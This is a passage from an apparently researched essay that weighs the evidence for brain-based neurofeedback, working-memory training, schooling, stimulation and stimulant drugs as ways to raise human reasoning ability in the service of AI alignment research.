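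A better source of labels might be a trick that Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly switched the pictures, handed over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. People failed to notice about three quarters of the switches, and often gave reasons for a choice they had never made, so the experimenters knew these could not be the real reasons. Repeating this in a scanner would produce labelled examples of rationalizing, but only about trivial choices that people had no strong wish to defend. A program trained on them might not recognize the same thing in a scientist defending a theory after ten years' work on it.

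A reliable way to label rationalization would also make the scanner less necessary. If researchers could tell from a person's answers that he had just rationalized, they could tell him so without scanning him. The scanner would be worth having only if a program trained on staged examples also detected rationalization in private thoughts that nobody could label. That would be hard to check, because researchers would have no labels to compare the program's output with.

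### Reading a state of mind from blood flow

Skipping the labels and just showing people the activity in the regions that Westen's team identified would be risky. Most brain regions take part in many kinds of thought, so activity in one of them is weak evidence for any particular kind, as the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack explained in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). He gave the example of Broca's area, which is known for its role in language. In a database of published experiments, about 19 per cent of language studies reported activity there, but so did about 8 per cent of other studies. Somebody who starts with even odds that a task involves language should therefore raise the estimate to only 69 per cent on seeing that Broca's area is active. The regions in Westen's study also respond to rewards, memories and thoughts about oneself, so a trainee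 might set off the light by remembering a holiday.

Many recent experiments instead use a decoder, a program that learns from labelled examples which pattern of brain activity goes with which mental state. The patterns span many voxels, the small cubes of tissue into which an fMRI scan divides the brain. Each voxel is typically about three millimetres across and contains hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. Using a decoder is more specific than measuring how active a whole region is, but the quality of the labels limits how accurate the decoder can be.

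Pain ought to be an easier target than rationalization because experimenters can cause it and know when they did. In *Endogenous controllability of closed-loop brain-machine interfaces for pain* (2018), Zhang, Yoshida and colleagues gave 19 healthy volunteers electric shocks of two strengths. The volunteers could easily tell them apart, rating the strong shocks 5.9 out of 10 on average and the weak ones 2.0. The team trained a separate decoder for each person, using activity in the insula, a region that responds strongly to pain. On the first day, the decoders identified the strength of the shock correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The next day, when the team used the decoders live, accuracy fell to 56 per cent. The final version of the study is *Pain Control by Co-adaptive Learning in a Brain-Machine Interface* (2020).

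Brain scans of people doing mental tasks often change from one session to the next. In *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (2020), Elliott and colleagues combined 90 experiments with about 1,000 participants. They measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that differences between people stay the same from one scan to the next, and 0 means that the first scan doesn't predict the second. The average was about 0.4, which is too low to conclude much about an individual. Kragel and colleagues replied in 2021 that patterns across many voxels can be far more reliable than the average activity of a region. A personal decoder also only has to find the same person's pattern again, so the overnight fall in accuracy in the pain study is a more relevant warning than Elliott's figure, which concerns differences between people.

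There is also some doubt about what the fMRI signal measures. Researchers usually assume that when nerve cells work harder, blood flow rises by more than the cells need, so the blood in that area contains more oxygen. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring oxygen use alongside the fMRI signal in 40 people as they did calculations, recalled events from their own lives or rested. In about 40 per cent of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. *Task-evoked deactivations* (2026) found something similar for glucose, the brain's main fuel. During one mental task, glucose use rose in the posterior cingulate although the fMRI signal there stayed flat or fell.

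Epp's team found the mismatch particularly in the default mode network, a group of regions that tend to be active when people think about themselves or their past. It includes the posterior cingulate, the precuneus and much of the medial prefrontal cortex, so it overlaps heavily with the areas in Westen's study. The finding matters most for claims about which part of the brain does the rationalizing. A decoder could still work, because a pattern can reliably indicate a mental state even if nobody knows whether the cells involved are working more or less.

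### Learning from a late signal

Blood flow takes several seconds to respond to nerve activity, so any fMRI display lags behind the activity it shows. People say about fifteen words in six seconds at an ordinary speed, so by the time a feedback light came on, a trainee could be two thoughts further along and would have to guess which thought had caused it. *Self-regulation strategy, feedback timing and hemodynamic properties modulate learning* (2017) studied this problem with a computer model of the visual cortex and found that learning depends on both when the feedback comes and how blood flow responds.

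People can still learn despite the delay, as neuroscientists at Princeton showed in 2015. They trained people to sustain their attention, using pictures that blended a face with a scene. Participants had to concentrate on one and ignore the other. Those watching the scenes, for example, might have to press a button for every indoor scene but not for outdoor ones. Indoor scenes made up 90 per cent of the pictures. Before training, participants wrongly pressed the button for 31 per cent of the rare pictures.

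A decoder trained on each person's scans correctly identified whether that person was attending to faces or scenes 78 per cent of the time. When the person's attention wandered, the computer faded the picture they were supposed to watch and strengthened the distraction. This made the task harder, so that small lapses became noticeable. After one training session in the scanner, the 16 participants did better at the task on another day, without feedback. Another 16 people saw pictures that changed according to somebody else's brain activity, and they did not reliably improve. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Feedback based on reaction times, which needs no scanner, had no clear benefit over fake feedback.

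This is probably the most encouraging result for Yudkowsky's idea, because attention, like rationalization, can slip without a person noticing. But the experimenters could label attention well because they had told participants what to watch. They also tested participants only on the task they had practised, so nobody knows whether the participants became more attentive when driving or reading.

A group at a research institute in Kyoto developed a method called decoded neurofeedback, which can teach people something without anyone telling them what they are learning. Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, trained a decoder to identify which of three angles of stripes a person was seeing from the activity in their visual cortex. They then took the stripes away, chose one angle for each of ten participants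 and asked them to "somehow" use the back of their brain to enlarge a green disc, which appeared six seconds later. The disc was bigger when the brain activity was more like the response to the chosen angle, and participants earned more money for a bigger disc.

After five or ten days of this, the participants had become better at recognizing the chosen angle in very noisy images, but no better at recognizing the other two. The participants who improved the most were those who had produced the right pattern most often and most strongly. None had worked out what the disc meant, and when the researchers asked them to guess their angle, they did no better than chance.

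In 2016 the group used the method to change how much people liked certain faces. For *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region*, Shibata and colleagues asked participants to rate 400 faces from one to ten, and picked out faces that each person neither liked nor disliked. Over three days, 12 people earned money by producing brain activity typical of liking while they looked at these faces, and another 12 by producing activity typical of disliking. Ratings rose in the first group, fell in the second, and did not change in six people who saw the faces without feedback. Again, nobody realized what the training was for. The comparison between the two trained groups is strong because both had the same instructions and the same kind of reward. But the researchers measured the effect only 20 minutes after training ended, and liking a stranger's face is much simpler than judging an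 argument fairly.

### Real and sham feedback

*Physiological artefact control in real-time fMRI neurofeedback* (Zhang, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how well people learn to control a brain signal. It covers 227 studies and combines the 47 that allowed a comparison of real and fake feedback on how active a brain region was. By the last training run, people who got real feedback controlled the signal better by 0.69 standard deviations, which would put the average trainee ahead of about three quarters of those who got fake feedback.

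Galang, Velásquez and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationships between real-time neurofeedback training parameters*, which covered only healthy adults. Control of the fMRI signal improved by just 0.19 standard deviations between the first and last sessions. The two figures measure different things, and both could be right if people learn most of what they can on the first day. Shibata's participants, for example, were already producing the target pattern on their first day of feedback. Galang and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 38 per cent of people never learn to control the signal.

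Both figures describe brain activity, which people can learn to control without getting any other benefit. Pain researchers have been trying to make such control useful for the longest time. In 2005 Christopher deCharms and his colleagues trained eight healthy people to raise and lower activity in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in pain. When the participants changed the activity, the pain they felt from a heated probe changed too. Four comparison groups trained without valid feedback from that region, for instance by watching a recording of somebody else's brain activity, and did not show this effect. The team also trained eight patients with chronic pain. These patients reported more relief than four others who had learned to control bodily signals such as heart rate.

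The study attracted a lot of attention, and deCharms's company, Omneuron, registered a larger placebo-controlled trial with US government funding. The registry entry, *Treatment Of Chronic Pain Using Real Time fMRI*, still lists the trial's status as unknown. *Neurofeedback for Pain Management*, a 2020 review, found only five studies of fMRI feedback for pain, only two of which involved patients. In *Self-Regulation of Brain Activity in Patients with Postherpetic Neuralgia* (2015), a double-blind study of the nerve pain that can follow shingles, six of eight patients learned to control the region that deCharms had used. Participants in *Cortical networks underlying successful control of nociceptive processing using real-time fMRI* learned to control a similar area, but their pain ratings did not change.

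Decoders have not clearly solved this problem. In *Modulating subjective pain perception with decoded Montreal Neurological Institute-space neurofeedback* (2024), Berman, Cushing and colleagues used a pattern of brain activity that earlier researchers had linked to the psychological side of pain. Neither the 16 participants nor the experimenters knew what the training was for. Participants learned to reduce the pattern but not to increase it. Those who controlled it better reported a corresponding change in pain, which is promising but could have other causes in such a small group.

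Results for psychiatric conditions are no better in trials with a proper sham. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms* (2025) found only two trials that compared fMRI feedback with sham feedback for post-traumatic stress disorder. Their combined effect was −0.05 standard deviations, which is practically zero, but they had so few patients that the true effect could be anywhere from a moderate benefit to a moderate harm. The reviewers had very low confidence in the estimate.

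Small samples are a problem throughout the field. The studies in Galang's review had 16 participants on average. A trial with 16 people in each group has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is about one standard deviation or larger, which would be very large for any kind of training. Baecke, Lützkendorf and Bernarding (2026), in *The Impact of Visual Feedback Design on Self-Regulation Performance and Learning*, tested only nine people. *Modulating the sense of agency in functional neurological disorder* (2025) had no sham group, mainly because of a lack of resources.

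This part of the problem would be fairly cheap to fix. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations reliably, a trial needs about 400 people in each group. Scanning all 800 people for five hours each at $500 an hour would cost about $2 million. A determined team could probably finish such a trial in two or three years. But the team would first need a decoder worth testing, which requires good labels and not just more scanning.

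### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a detector existed, and people rationalized in 10 per cent of the moments it monitored. Suppose also that it flagged 80 per cent of rationalizations (its sensitivity) and correctly left 80 per cent of honest moments unflagged (its specificity). In 1,000 moments, it would flag 80 of the 100 rationalizations, but also 180 of the 900 honest moments. Only 80 of the 260 flags, or 31 per cent, would be correct.

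That detector is far better than Zhang and Yoshida's pain decoders, which were 60 per cent sensitive and 67 per cent specific on the first day, and 51 per cent sensitive and 63 per cent specific when they ran live on the second. The table applies the pain decoders' figures to rationalization.

| Detector | Correct alarms per 1,000 moments | False alarms per 1,000 moments | Share of alarms that are right |
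| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary detector (80% sensitive, 80% specific) | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| As good as the pain decoders on day one | 60 | 297 | 17% |
| As good as the pain decoders in live use | 51 | 333 | 13% |

An alarm that sounded at random would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the live pain decoders would barely beat it. False alarms are common because most moments are honest, so the best way to improve the detector is to make it more specific. With sensitivity still at 80 per cent, specificity would have to reach about 91 per cent for half the alarms to be right, and 99 per cent for nine in ten.

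These figures are a bigger problem for judging a particular thought than for training a habit. The imaginary detector sounds four times as often during rationalization as during honest thinking, so a learner could notice the difference after a handful of episodes. The live pain decoders would sound in 51 per cent of rationalizations and 37 per cent of honest moments. Noticing that difference reliably, by the usual statistical standards, would take roughly 110 episodes of rationalization, spread over about 1,100 moments. Shibata's participants also learned from a noisy signal, but they could try to produce the target pattern whenever they liked. A trainee can't easily rationalize on purpose, because a person who knows he is rationalizing has already noticed what the training is meant to teach him to notice.

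False alarms could also do harm. A researcher who trusted the imaginary detector would doubt 180 sound thoughts for every 80 bad ones, and if she dropped a line of reasoning at each alarm, she would abandon more good ideas than bad. If she noticed how often the detector was wrong, she might reasonably start to ignore it or, less reasonably, ignore it only when she disliked the result.

### What the trainee would learn

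Neurofeedback rewards people for changing the signal, however they do it, so there are easier ways to silence a rationalization alarm than reasoning honestly. One is to breathe differently, which changes the amount of carbon dioxide in the blood. That alters blood flow in the brain, and with it the fMRI signal. Zhang and Weiss's review warns that trainees may use this trick, yet 69 per cent of the studies it covers did not report any live correction for breathing or heartbeat. Studies with a correction found effects just as large as the others, so breathing probably doesn't explain most of what people learn, though it would still tempt anyone eager to look rational.

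A trainee might also find that the alarm doesn't go off when he thinks about something dull or avoids the questions he cares about most. If the decoder had learned to detect the discomfort of meeting unwelcome evidence, he could prevent the alarm by learning to feel calm. The detector's readings would then improve even though he rationalized as much as before, and he would lose the uneasy feeling that sometimes makes people stop and think again.

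Research on lie detection shows how easily people can defeat a brain scan. Detecting lies is similar to detecting rationalization, but easier, because experimenters can tell people when to lie. *Lying in the scanner* (Ganis et al., 2011) describes a test that correctly identified every liar when participants cooperated. When they were taught to make imperceptible finger or toe movements on seeing certain items, accuracy dropped to 33 per cent. Those participants were trying to fool the test, but a neurofeedback trainee could stumble on a similar trick without meaning to, since the feedback would reward it each time.

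People can also fail when they are honestly trying to help the decoder. The volunteers in Zhang and Yoshida's pain study had good reason to help, because a machine used the decoder's output to choose weaker shocks. They tried imagining pain, distracting themselves, predicting the next shock or doing nothing. Fifteen of the 19 believed they had influenced the machine. But activity in the insula became harder to decode on the day they were trying, even with new decoders trained on that day's scans. Activity in one small region near the front of the brain did become easier to decode, but the machine was not using that region. The volunteers' confidence was a poor guide to what their brains were doing, which is discouraging for a method meant to improve self-knowledge.

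The Kyoto experiments don't tell participants the aim, so that they can't use deliberate tricks. This is good science, but it doesn't fit well with the purpose of the training. Shibata's participants came to like or dislike certain faces without knowing why. Researchers at the same institute have also used decoded neurofeedback to make people more or less confident in simple visual judgements without changing their accuracy. A similar method might make an overconfident researcher less confident, which could be useful, but she would be no better at telling which of her beliefs to doubt. Yudkowsky wanted people to catch themselves reasoning backwards, and to do that they have to know what they are looking for.

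### Whether it would last outside the scanner

Some effects of decoded neurofeedback do last. Amano, Shibata and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had trained people to associate vertical stripes with red, so that black and white stripes looked slightly reddish. The effect was still there three to five months later. But this is a simple link in the early visual system, and people rarely have a reason to unlearn it. Rationalizing is often rewarded, because it protects people's pride and keeps them on good terms with their friends, and a trainee would return to those rewards after leaving the scanner.

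Even where the goal is practical, researchers have seldom tested people in everyday life. In one recent trial, decoded neurofeedback reduced signs of threat in the brains of people with phobias. The team left it to a larger trial to test whether the patients coped better when they met what they feared. Computer exercises meant to improve general thinking skills have often failed at this step, when people move on to tasks unlike the ones they practised.

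A fair test of anti-rationalization training would therefore need a measure that doesn't depend on the scanner. For example, weeks after training, researchers could give participants new arguments for and against something they believe, then have judges rate their reasoning without knowing who had received real feedback. To test the alignment plan, the trial should use hard technical questions to which participants already have a favourite answer. Nobody has run a trial like this, so the size of the effect on rationalization in adults is unknown.

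### EEG and other sensors

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It detects changes within milliseconds, which would remove the wait for blood flow. The equipment is also cheap enough to use at home, so somebody could train for hundreds of hours instead of five. In Galang's review, people improved their control of EEG signals by 0.40 standard deviations between the first and last sessions, about twice the gain for fMRI.

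However, EEG locates brain activity imprecisely, and it also picks up electrical signals from muscles in the face and scalp. A trainee might therefore learn to quiet a rationalization alarm by relaxing her forehead rather than by rationalizing less. *EEG-Neurofeedback Targeting Gamma Oscillations at the Parieto-Occipital Region Reduces Pain Perception* describes a trial in which 88 healthy people received real or sham feedback on fast brain waves. Its reviewers doubted that the team had ruled out muscle activity, which it had recorded in only half of the trial, and noted that the display probably made people move their eyes a lot. In another double-blind trial, real feedback strengthened a slower brain rhythm and sham feedback did not, but reviewers judged the evidence that the feedback itself had reduced pain to be incomplete.

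Functional near-infrared spectroscopy shines light through the skull and is more portable than an fMRI scanner. It also measures blood flow, so it has the same delay, and it reaches only the brain's surface. Sweat sensors and eye trackers are even cheaper, but they mostly pick up arousal, and people can rationalize calmly, especially when they have defended the same view for years. These devices would make training easier to deliver, but each would need the same labelled examples of rationalization before anyone could use it as a detector.

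## Cognitive training and the attempt to raise general intelligence

Cognitive training means practising demanding mental exercises, usually on a computer, in the hope of becoming better at thinking in general. It needs no scanner and no detector of rationalizing, so psychologists have tested it far more thoroughly than neurofeedback. People who train nearly always get better at the exercise itself. Sometimes they also improve on similar tasks, which psychologists call near transfer. The alignment plan requires far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the ones practised, because alignment research isn't much like the exercises.

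### How dual n-back works

The best-known exercise is dual n-back. A person watches a grid of three by three squares. Every three seconds a square lights up and a voice reads out a letter. The person presses one key if the square is the same as the one *n* steps earlier, and another key if the letter is. When *n* is 2, a round might begin like this:

| Step | Square | Letter | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
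| 1 | Top left | K | None |
| 2 | Centre right | T | None |
| 3 | Top left | M | Square key (same square as step 1) |
| 4 | Bottom centre | T | Letter key (same letter as step 2) |
| 5 | Top left | M | Both keys (both match step 3) |

The player has to remember the last two pairs of square and letter, compare each new pair with the older of those two, and keep updating the list. The program raises *n* when the player does well and lowers it when the player struggles, so the task never becomes easy. A typical session has 20 rounds and takes about half an hour.

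The exercise trains working memory, the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind and use them, as in mental arithmetic. Its inventors hoped to raise fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. Psychologists often measure this with matrix puzzles, in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. In *Dual n-Back FAQ*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern summarizes the original theory that unfamiliar mental tasks all seem to pass through one central bottleneck, which may be working memory. If so, widening it should make people better at every kind of reasoning.

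Working memory and fluid intelligence are correlated. Supporters of the training wrote in Scientific American that differences in working memory account for at least 25 per cent of the differences in fluid intelligence. *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (2013), by Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, cites studies that put the figure at about 50 per cent. But a correlation doesn't guarantee that training one will raise the other. People with a strong grip tend to have strong legs, yet squeezing a hand exerciser does nothing for the legs. As Redick and his colleagues point out, half of the variation in each ability is unrelated to the other, so working memory could improve a good deal without affecting reasoning. Only an experiment can settle the matter, which is why *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) treats training studies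 as a test of the theory.

### The 2008 result and the attempts to repeat it

*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), by Susanne Jaeggi and three colleagues, reported the first big success. Half of about 70 young adults practised dual n-back for 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and the other half did no training. The trained people improved more on matrix puzzles, and those who trained for more days seemed to gain more. Redick's team lists the effect as 0.68 standard deviations, which would be about ten IQ points. The psychologist Robert Sternberg declared fluid intelligence "trainable to a significant and meaningful degree", and companies were soon selling the exercise.

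In 2009 David Moody objected to how Jaeggi's team had given the tests. The puzzles get progressively harder, and the test most participants took normally allows 45 minutes. Jaeggi's team gave some groups only ten, so many participants would never have reached the hard puzzles that call for the most reasoning. Moody also thought the training resembled the test. According to Learning Spy's *Making kids cleverer part 2*, he described the training as "well-designed to facilitate performance on that test", although the researchers had presented the two as entirely different.

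Redick and his colleagues found further problems. The 2008 paper combined four small experiments, some with only seven or eight people in each group. The 8-day groups took a different puzzle test from the others, and the 19-day groups had twice as long to complete the test as the 12-day and 17-day groups. The 8-day and 12-day experiments found no significant benefit. The 17-day experiment was the only one in which the two groups started level and then separated, as they did in the graph of the combined results. So the apparent benefit of longer training might have come from differences between the experiments.

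Jaeggi answered some of these criticisms with a larger study in 2010. She gave everyone the same two puzzle tests and compared 25 people who trained on dual n-back with 43 who did no training. On one test, the trained group improved by 0.98 standard deviations and the untrained group by 0.10. On the other, the gains were 0.49 and 0.29, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A real rise in general reasoning ought to appear on both tests, since they contain the same kind of puzzle.

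In Redick's own, more demanding trial, 24 young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back over about six weeks. Another 29 spent as long on an equally difficult game that involved searching for a letter F among similar shapes, and 20 did no training. The researchers chose the search game because earlier work had found no connection between working memory and skill at visual search. They did not tell participants to expect an improvement. Everyone took 17 tests of reasoning, memory, knowledge, speed and multitasking before, halfway through and after the training period.

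Both training groups improved at their own games, but neither gained more than the untrained group on any of the 17 tests. Three of the reasoning tests were so short that many people scored near the maximum before training, which left them little room to improve, and the researchers did not assign everyone to groups at random. The trial was big enough to detect the large effects that Jaeggi had reported, but it could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

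The participants' impressions did not match their scores. Ten of 23 people in the dual n-back group said the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with five of 49 in the other two groups. One reported being better at multitasking, but the researchers had measured multitasking in three ways and found no gain. This suggests that asking people whether they feel smarter is an unreliable way to judge augmentation.

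Other teams got similar results. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013) describes another trial with 20 sessions of dual n-back, a trained comparison group and an untrained one. People kept their skill at the games for at least six months but did not improve at anything else. Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016), in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, tested 57 people aged 30 to 60, the age range of most working scientists, and again found no benefit.

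More practice has not helped either. In one of the later trials that Gwern lists in *‘DNB’ directory*, Watrin and colleagues (2021) trained over a hundred teenagers in working memory for two years and found no sign of a rise in intelligence. In about 2010, a few people at MIRI ran a one-week trial of dual n-back. Thirteen people took intelligence tests, and some of them practised the game. One person involved concluded that it didn't make anyone smarter. Others involved said the trial was too small to show anything, and they were surely right.

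### Why the comparison group matters

The choice of comparison group explains much of the disagreement. People usually do better the second time they take an intelligence test, so every trial needs a group that takes the tests twice without the training. But if that group does nothing in between, training isn't the only difference, because the trained people have also spent weeks with the researchers, may expect to improve, and may try harder on the second test. An active control group, which spends the same time on some other plausible exercise, removes most of these other differences.

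Melby-Lervåg and Hulme measured how much the choice of control group matters in an analysis that Redick's team cites. They combined 22 comparisons between people who had trained their working memory and people who had not. On average, training raised scores on non-verbal reasoning tests by 0.19 standard deviations, or about three IQ points. The gain was 0.38 standard deviations in the 12 comparisons with an untrained control group and 0.00 in the ten with an active control group.

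Expectation could produce a difference of this size. *Placebo effects in brain training* (Bownds, 2016) describes an experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, who recruited people with two advertisements, one of which promised cognitive improvement. Everyone took reasoning tests, did the same hour of training, and was tested again the next day. Those who had answered the advertisement promising improvement gained the equivalent of five to ten IQ points, and the others gained nothing. An hour of training is very unlikely to raise intelligence that much. However, people chose which advertisement to answer, so the groups may have differed from the start, and a later study by Vodyanyk and colleagues found no evidence of such expectation effects. Journals' preference for positive results from small trials may also explain part of the difference.

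In Redick's trial, the visual search group did no better than people who had done nothing. This answers a possible objection from defenders of training, that the comparison exercise might also make people smarter and so hide a real gain. Jaeggi has defended training differently, arguing that it helps only those who get much better at the trained task. In a study of children, she divided the trained group by how much they had improved and found gains in reasoning among those who had improved most. But this loses the advantage of random assignment, because children who improve quickly at a hard game may be more motivated or more able than the rest, and might have gained more on the puzzles anyway.

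In 2015 Jaeggi and her colleagues combined 20 studies of n-back training in young and middle-aged adults and estimated a gain of 0.24 standard deviations, or three to four IQ points. They argued that the type of control group did not explain the gain. In 2016 Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme published a larger analysis of 87 papers on working-memory training of all kinds. They found no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic compared with active control groups. Contrary to the bottleneck theory's prediction, studies with larger gains in working memory did not show larger gains in other abilities. RIOT IQ's *Can brain training programs raise IQ* quotes their conclusion that "there is no good evidence that working memory training improves intelligence test scores".

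The same year, Simons and six other psychologists reviewed more than 130 papers that companies and supporters had cited in favour of brain training. They found plenty of evidence that people improve at the tasks they practise, less evidence that they improve at similar tasks, and little evidence that training helps with distantly related tasks or everyday life. Also in 2016, the company behind Lumosity, the most popular brain-training website, paid $2 million to settle US government charges that it had deceived customers about the benefits of its games.

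Sala and Gobet, in *Cognitive Training Does Not Enhance General Cognition*, conclude that training in music or video games, like working memory training, does not improve general cognition. In Medical Xpress (2017) they explained why games had seemed promising. People who play video games do better than non-players on many mental tests, but non-players don't catch up when researchers train them. Presumably people with quick minds are more likely to take up games.

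A case from 1980 helps explain why far transfer is so rare. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon paid a student to practise repeating strings of digits. After more than 230 hours, he could repeat 79 digits instead of seven. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as running times. His working memory had not grown, and when the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six. Something similar may happen in dual n-back. The best player in Redick's trial reached *n* = 10 and reported grouping items in threes and picturing each letter inside its square.

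The most striking recent result comes from ACTIVE, an American trial that enrolled 2,802 people aged 65 and over. In February 2026 researchers reported that, after 20 years, participants who had trained their speed at spotting objects on a screen and returned for booster sessions were about 25 per cent less likely to have a dementia diagnosis than those who had done no training. Memory and reasoning training brought no clear reduction. If the result holds up, it is very good news for public health, but postponing decline in old age is different from raising healthy adults above their own best. The comparison group also had no training of any kind.

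### Leverage Research and the self-improvement loop

Leverage Research, a Californian non-profit, tried to build on methods like these to change the world. It began in 2011 and recruited partly from the same circles as MIRI. That summer, three of its members surveyed ways of making people smarter. *Intelligence Amplification Map* (Anders, 2021), by the group's founder, describes the work. The researchers hoped to start a feedback loop in which they would make themselves smarter, use their new intelligence to find better methods, and so on.

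Such a loop takes off only if each round of research makes the next at least as productive, which is far harder than finding a single method that works. If the first round adds three IQ points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and their sum never exceeds six points.

The lead researcher, Joe Corabi, quickly assessed 46 methods, including brain-training games, meditation, drugs, blueberries and electrical stimulation. He scored each from one to five for the size of its effect, the importance of what it improved, its chance of working and its cost, but left some scores blank for lack of information. Leverage did not test most of the methods itself. Corabi was undecided about dual n-back and noted Moody's criticism of the 2008 study. He noticed that people could master some of Lumosity's games quickly by learning tricks.

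Only four methods seemed likely to have notable effects, and all were memory techniques. The best known is the method of loci, in which a person imagines a familiar route and places a vivid picture of each item at a stop along it. The peg method attaches the pictures to a numbered list learned beforehand, and the chaining method links them in a story. Chunking splits a long string into short groups, as people do with phone numbers. These techniques work. The 2006 world memory champion used the method of loci to memorize 1,040 random digits in half an hour. In *Memory Techniques in the Intelligence Community*, Herr (2025) found that memory training helped people recall key details from intelligence reports.

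But Corabi admitted that storing facts this way is not much better than having them on a piece of paper. The facts don't "sink in", so it is hard to draw inferences from them without a lot of further rehearsal. An alignment researcher already has paper, a computer and a search engine. The techniques could save her some time, but nobody thinks poor memory is the reason alignment remains unsolved.

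Leverage chose cognitive training as the subject of its next report, which Anders listed as "forthcoming" when he published the survey in October 2021. The report does not seem to have appeared since. Leverage's own history suggests that it instead turned to training based on its own psychological theories. By June 2014, according to the organization, it had ruled out amplifying intelligence through drugs, which it considered too unlikely to work in the near term, or through other direct effects on the brain. It then turned down a $10 million venture fund to concentrate on the training.

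The project's members still hoped for a feedback loop after this change. At its peak the project had 45 people, and by its own estimate it used about 140 person-years and $3.8 million. Its members developed hundreds of techniques and believed these made them better at self-improvement. Leverage Research's *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024) describes some of the methods. In one, a person stated a belief while intending to tell the truth, and watched for hesitation as a sign that he did not really hold it. The researchers then tried to predict how his beliefs and behaviour would change. They also came to think that some people could read others' beliefs by placing a hand on their shoulder, or even remotely.

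The project dissolved in June 2019. By then its teams had fallen out, and some members appeared to be suffering ill effects from this work on reading other people's beliefs, which Leverage calls intention research. A later inquiry estimated that three to five of the 45 had had very bad experiences. Leverage still thinks that minds can improve a great deal, but says that doing so proved harder than expected. It has not published controlled evidence that the training made its staff more intelligent. Its members' belief that they improved is weak evidence, especially since Redick's participants also reported gains that his tests did not detect.

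### What schooling does to IQ

The best evidence that anything raises intelligence-test scores on a large scale comes from ordinary schooling. People with more education have higher IQs, but this could simply be because clever children stay at school longer. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 sets of data, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that had tried to rule this out. The studies used three designs:

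| Design | How it works | Gain per extra year of school |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier test scores | Compare people who had the same IQ in childhood but left school at different ages | 1.2 IQ points |
| Change in the law | Compare people just before and after a rise in the school-leaving age | 2.1 IQ points |
| Age cut-off | Compare children of almost the same age who fall on either side of the date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

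The law changes are perhaps the most convincing evidence, because they kept many children in school regardless of ability. In Norway, a reform between the 1950s and 1970s added two years of compulsory schooling, and towns introduced it at different times. Brinch and Galloway compared the scores of young men from these towns when they were tested for military service at about 19, and estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling. The age cut-off gives a larger figure partly because researchers usually test children while they are still at school, when their lessons are fresh.

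Psychologists disagree about whether these gains are in general intelligence. A child might score higher by learning vocabulary, arithmetic and how to sit a test, without getting better at unfamiliar problems. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined this in 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. If education raises *g*, the factor common to all mental tests, people with more schooling should do better across the whole range. The data fitted better with the view that schooling had improved particular skills directly, though the study covered only one group of people and cannot rule out a small rise in *g*. Particular skills are worth having, but the alignment plan depends on people who can think of things that no teacher knows, and an improvement in taught skills is poor evidence that schooling could produce such people.

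The people who would work on alignment have usually spent about 20 years in education. Nobody has shown that a 21st year would add two more points, and a year of schooling takes far longer than a course of dual n-back. Schooling is good evidence that test scores can change, but it is less useful as a way to raise the scores of accomplished adults.

### Electrical stimulation and stimulant drugs

The most common form of electrical brain stimulation passes a weak direct current between electrodes on the scalp. In 2015, Horvath, Forte and Carter combined the studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any mental ability they examined. Critics said the experiments were too different to combine. Results for alternating current have been somewhat better. In 2023, Grover and colleagues reported small to moderate benefits across about 100 studies with a sham control.

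Stimulation may also help people learn a particular skill. In 2025 Zacharopoulos and colleagues gave 72 young adults either real or sham stimulation while they practised arithmetic over several days. Stimulation at the front of the brain helped those with weaker connections between the relevant brain regions, who would otherwise have tended to learn more slowly. Stimulation therefore seems more likely to help weaker learners catch up than to improve the best mathematicians.

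Drugs have a slightly better record. In 2020 Roberts and colleagues pooled placebo-controlled trials in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant used to treat attention disorders, improved performance on mental tests by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, improved it by 0.12, and amphetamine had no clear effect. These gains last only while the drug is active and are mostly on simple tests of memory and attention. The results are much less encouraging than a study mentioned in Anders's report, in which Ritalin raised students' SAT scores by 100 points.

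The drugs may worsen performance on harder problems. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy people methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo on different days, then asked them to fill an imaginary rucksack with the most valuable set of items that stayed within a weight limit. The task is hard because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of items. People worked longer and tried more combinations on the drugs, but their choices were less systematic and their solutions slightly worse. Those who had done better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on methylphenidate. If the same happens in research, a stimulant might help a tired scientist finish a dull task but hinder one attempting a new theory.

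### How far short these gains fall

The table converts the main estimates into IQ points, on the generous assumption that each is a gain in general intelligence.

| Method | Estimated gain (SD) | IQ points | Main limitation |
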